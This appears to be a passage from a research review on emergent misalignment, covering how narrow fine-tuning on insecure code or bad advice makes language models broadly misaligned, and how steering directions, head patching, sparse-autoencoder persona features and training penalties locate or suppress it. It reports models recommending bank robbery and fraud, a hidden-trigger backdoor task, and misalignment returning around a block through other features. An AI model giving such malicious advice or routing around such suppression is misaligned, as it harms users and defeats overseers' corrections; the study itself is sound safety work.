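DPO can shift probability to responses outside its training pairs, but none of these studies attributes that shift to particular components. The context-grounding audit compares two known answers, and the cue study follows a wrong option chosen in advance. Researchers would have to track which responses gained probability, then restore each component's original weights and check whether those gains disappeared.

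## Locating misbehaviour that spreads beyond narrow fine-tuning data

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after training on correct advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

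Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution because researchers know what they changed. They have the model before and after fine-tuning, the whole fine-tuning set, and often a matched set of good answers as a control. The test questions are clearly outside the fine-tuning set, though they may not be outside the pretraining data. The main difficulty is measuring the misbehaviour, because most of these models misbehave in only a minority of their answers. Researchers therefore have to sample many answers, and they usually use another language model to grade them.

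### A direction for misalignment

Researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using LoRA adapters in all 48 layers, after which 18.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then looked for a single direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. At each layer, they computed this direction much as Gupta and Gupta did, by subtracting the average activation over the tokens of aligned answers from the average over the tokens of misaligned ones.

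Adding a multiple of this direction at any single layer from 12 to 31 could make the original chat model misaligned. The central layers had the largest effect, with up to 50% of answers misaligned.

To remove a direction, they scaled it to a vector $\hat{d}$ of length 1 and subtracted the projection of the stream $h$ onto it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

In a second model, which had only nine small adapters, removing each layer's own direction reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 0%, and removing a single direction instead reduced it to 1%. The same medical direction also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

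Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, got weaker results with Qwen2.5-32B after training all its weights on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction from a band of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing it from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. When they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and added it to a related model, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions.

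The two studies also got different results on whether a direction found with one dataset works for another. The medical direction helped the sports model, but Drake and Eberstadt's code direction did not repair their medical model. Similarity between the directions doesn't explain this, because the pair that failed to transfer was the more similar one. After rescaling activations so that all directions varied equally, Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between their code and medical directions, but only 0.10 between medical and sports. The studies differed in model size, type of fine-tuning and choice of layers, any of which could be responsible.

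### Seventeen heads that repair medical advice

A direction does not identify the components that write along it. An exploratory experiment from 2026 searched for components directly, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of it fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The author ran both models on the same prompt and copied activations from the original into the fine-tuned one. The search covered 1,008 units: all 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward blocks, each containing 2,368 neurons. It had four steps:

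1. Rank the units by how much the adapter changed them, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these alone, and keep the ones that clearly moved the model towards safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions.
3. Test the remaining units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch patches that damage the model in general.
4. Combine units one at a time, keeping each new one only if the medical score improves and the science score stays above a limit.

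The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no feed-forward slices. The author then compared several repairs on 36 held-out medical questions. A language model graded the answers without being shown which method had produced them.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
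| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

A fall from 29 unsafe answers to one is too large to be sampling noise, but 36 questions are too few to rank the better methods reliably. The author asks readers to treat the numbers as worked examples, not measurements, because the experiment used one seed and two models. The second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first seemed to show no effect. After the author loosened the limit on the science score, the search found 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama.

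Copying the 17 heads increased the lead of the safe medical answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. It also increased the science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so the repair was not specific to medicine. The heads may affect a broader tendency to choose correct answers.

More importantly, all 36 questions were new to the model but medical, like the fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore located only the narrow misbehaviour. Patching the same heads on general questions would test whether this also stops the model from, for example, recommending a bank robbery.

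The effect of adding the misalignment direction to the original model also depended heavily on how it was measured. On multiple-choice questions, the direction appeared to install the bad behaviour, reducing the safe answers' lead from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction left it at 19.9. When the model wrote full answers to 15 questions, only two were unsafe, compared with one for the random direction. The author concludes that the behaviour is easier to repair than to install, but tested installation only by adding the direction, not by copying the heads from the bad model into the good one.

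### Where a change is installed and where it acts

According to the author, the fine-tuning deliberately placed its adapter in the feed-forward weights. If so, the 17 heads had the same weights in both models, and their outputs differed only because their inputs from the residual stream differed. For example, an adapter in layer 10 could change what a head in layer 14 attends to. Restoring that head's original output would block the effect without undoing the weight change that caused it. Patching can therefore find components that carry the effect to the output but whose own weights training did not change. Comparing the two models' weights would show where training made its changes.

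However, the description of the search doesn't quite fit this account. An adapter confined to feed-forward weights changes no attention heads, so if the units were ranked by how much the adapter changed them, the top 200 should all have been feed-forward slices. Either the adapter also changed attention weights or the ranking treated heads differently. Until someone checks this, the experiment is not clear evidence that a feed-forward change acted through unchanged heads.

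The Qwen2.5-14B study offers better evidence for the distinction. Its simplest model had one rank-1 adapter, on the matrix through which a feed-forward block writes its output. Such an adapter has a vector $A$ that reads the block's activations $x$ and a vector $B$ that it writes to the stream:

$$\Delta W x = (A \cdot x)\,B$$

The adapter's output always lies along $B$, but $B$ had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Adding each vector separately to the original model produced more similar changes in later activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.42.

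Removing the misalignment direction from $B$ reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing it from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced it by 76%. With only one adapter, the stream at that point is the original model's stream plus a multiple of $B$, so the larger reduction must come partly from removing a component already in the original model's stream. The size of the reduction therefore does not measure how much of the misalignment fine-tuning introduced.

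The broad and narrow effects may also have partly separate sources. In the model with nine adapters, two seemed to specialise in bad medical advice and six in general misalignment. The researchers chose these groups using classifiers that were only 60% to 69% accurate, but steering with each group separately supported the division.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They trained the autoencoder on middle-layer activations from pretraining text. They then ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and tested the top 1,000 by steering. Ten of these features strongly controlled misalignment while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%.

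The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona", was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making the bad answers in the fine-tuning set more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely. This fits earlier work, described in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), which found that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject.

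The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Across the models in the study, the change in this one feature's activation perfectly separated aligned models from misaligned ones.

No single feature accounts for all of the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues note that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. The method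 does not identify which heads or neurons write these features.

In the 17-head experiment, the author tried a related method, training a crosscoder (a feature dictionary shared by two models), but found no feature specific to the bad model. The persona account could explain this, because a character learned in pretraining would be present in both models and differ only in strength.

### Attributing an answer to features

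A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without causing the misbehaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore ranks features by their estimated effect on an answer. The method needs only the misaligned model and prompts to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer $C$ and sometimes a good answer $C'$.

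Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on an answer. The loss is higher when the answer is less likely. Replacing the activation's projection onto $d_i$ with its average value changes the loss by approximately

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

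This is the same first-order approximation as attribution patching. If the gradient along the feature is −0.2 and the projection is 2.5 above average, the score is 0.5, meaning the feature made the answer more likely.

The method averages the scores over the prompt and subtracts the result for $C'$ from the result for $C$. Because a transformer reads from left to right, the prompt's activations are the same whichever answer follows. At each token, the difference is therefore

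$$-\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Usually, a feature scores highly if it is unusually active on the prompt and favours the bad answer over the good one. The method gives no credit to features that become active only after the answer has begun, so it could miss a character the model adopts halfway through a reply.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers to study a model trained on inaccurate health information. They steered the model with the top 100 features ranked by attribution and, separately, with the top 100 ranked by change in activation. More of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes inappropriately validated a user's beliefs.

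The top feature was the same for both models. It was most active on heated political writing, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". Steering with it had the largest effect on both behaviours, but this doesn't show how much it contributes to either one without steering. Measuring that would require removing only the feature's excess activation from the misaligned model.

### Misalignment that returns after blocking

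If a few features cause the misbehaviour, preventing them from growing during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could both induce and repair misalignment, then fine-tuned the original model on incorrect financial advice with an added penalty. For a feature associated with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

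$$\max(0,\; z - z_{\text{base}})^2$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation in the model being trained and $z_{\text{base}}$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 costs 0.09, while a fall costs nothing. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to falls instead. A constant $\lambda$ sets its weight in the total loss.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers |
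|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

The strongest penalty also made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 largely avoided this while still reducing misalignment from 38% to 3%. The model continued to give bad financial advice, as it was trained to do. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on other subjects, by an average of 93% across six of them at $\lambda$ = 13,000. Penalising random features did not achieve this.

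These results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so it did not require those layers to learn a way around the block. In another test, they copied the original model's activations at layer 20 into the retrained model for each token it generated. This eliminated the misalignment, so the later layers were not producing it by themselves.

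Earlier layers most likely learned to send a similar signal through features that the penalty did not cover. A new search of layer 20 found more features that could steer misalignment, and blocking these along with the original 20 features kept the rate lower during long training. Alternatively, the original features may have changed meaning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but Lim and colleagues' results show that a dictionary can cover the right activations and still identify the wrong features.

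The first attribution could still be correct even though misalignment returned. The 20 features may have been the main cause of misalignment in the original fine-tuned model, and the penalty may then have led training to produce it through a different mechanism. An attribution made on one model may not hold for a model later trained to suppress the features it identified.

Steering a model away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds, while steering with random directions lowered it slightly. They think training compensated by pushing harder towards misalignment. But in Qwen2.5-32B, removing the direction during training on insecure code reduced misalignment to 2.0% of coherent prose answers, compared with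 5.1% when they removed a random direction.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to the training data, but the interventions also differed, and that difference may matter more. A model can offset a fixed vector added to its activations by writing in the opposite direction, but writing more along a direction has no effect if the intervention removes that direction. Testing both interventions on both datasets in the same model would distinguish the two explanations.

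### When fine-tuning adds a constant vector

Some broad generalisation has a simpler explanation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that apply fine-tuning data in unexpected ways. One model learned to choose risky options in invented scenarios and afterwards described itself as risk-seeking, although the training data never labelled any option as risky. These tasks do not involve emergent misalignment, but they raise the same question of how narrow training affects other prompts.

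They trained Gemma 3 12B with an adapter on one layer's feed-forward block and recorded what it added to the block's output. They did this for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On nearly all pairs of tokens, the added vectors lay along the same line. The adapter's effect was therefore close to

$$\Delta W x \approx c(x)\,v$$

where $v$ is fixed and only the scale $c(x)$ depends on the input. This alone does not make the addition constant, since $c(x)$ could vary or even change sign. They therefore replaced the adapter with a fixed vector taken from its average output. On a task in which the model had to identify a hidden mathematical function, this reproduced some of the generalisation, though less reliably than the adapter did. Vectors that they trained directly matched or beat the adapters on every task except one involving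 a hidden trigger.

For the hidden functions, and for cities hidden behind codenames, they added the vector only at the codename. For the risk task, they added it only at the last token before the answer. The vector was therefore not constant across token positions in these tasks.

In the trigger task, a constant vector produced behaviour that depended on the prompt. The model had to choose risky options only when a particular trigger appeared, and adding the same vector at the last token every time made it do so almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector probably changes the queries of later attention heads so that they attend to the trigger when it is present. Restoring those heads' original queries removed the effect. The out-of-distribution test was whether the model would report having a trigger, and neither the vector nor the adapter led it to do so.

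If fine-tuning adds a constant vector, many later components will change their outputs even though training changed only one place. An analyst who ranks those components would be measuring their response to the vector and could miss the vector itself. But a constant vector does not explain every case of broad generalisation. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest parts of the weight change from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment returned gradually as they restored more of it, which suggests that the change was spread over many directions.

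### Low-rank, full and preference training

Most of these experiments used LoRA, and the results may depend on it. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. They measured whether each model's activations had moved towards the misalignment direction (positive cosine similarity) or away from it.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine similarity |
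|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

One suggested explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing malicious character instead. The pattern is not general, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time, and adapters trained on insecure code had little effect on smaller Qwen models at any rank. Still, components found in a model with a small adapter may not matter in one fully fine-tuned on the same data.

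This comparison covers two supervised methods, so it does not show whether DPO would produce the same spread of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. Researchers could test DPO by using the matched good and bad medical advice as preference pairs, with the bad answers preferred, and then repeating the direction and patching experiments.

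The closest evidence from preference data concerns a reward model, which scores responses instead of writing them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training such a model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. Narrow preference training of any kind brought its representations of sound and harmful responses closer together, but only harmful data then moved the harmful ones to the side that receives high scores. Preference data can therefore cause broad changes too, though a language model trained with DPO has no separate scoring layer and might change in a different way.
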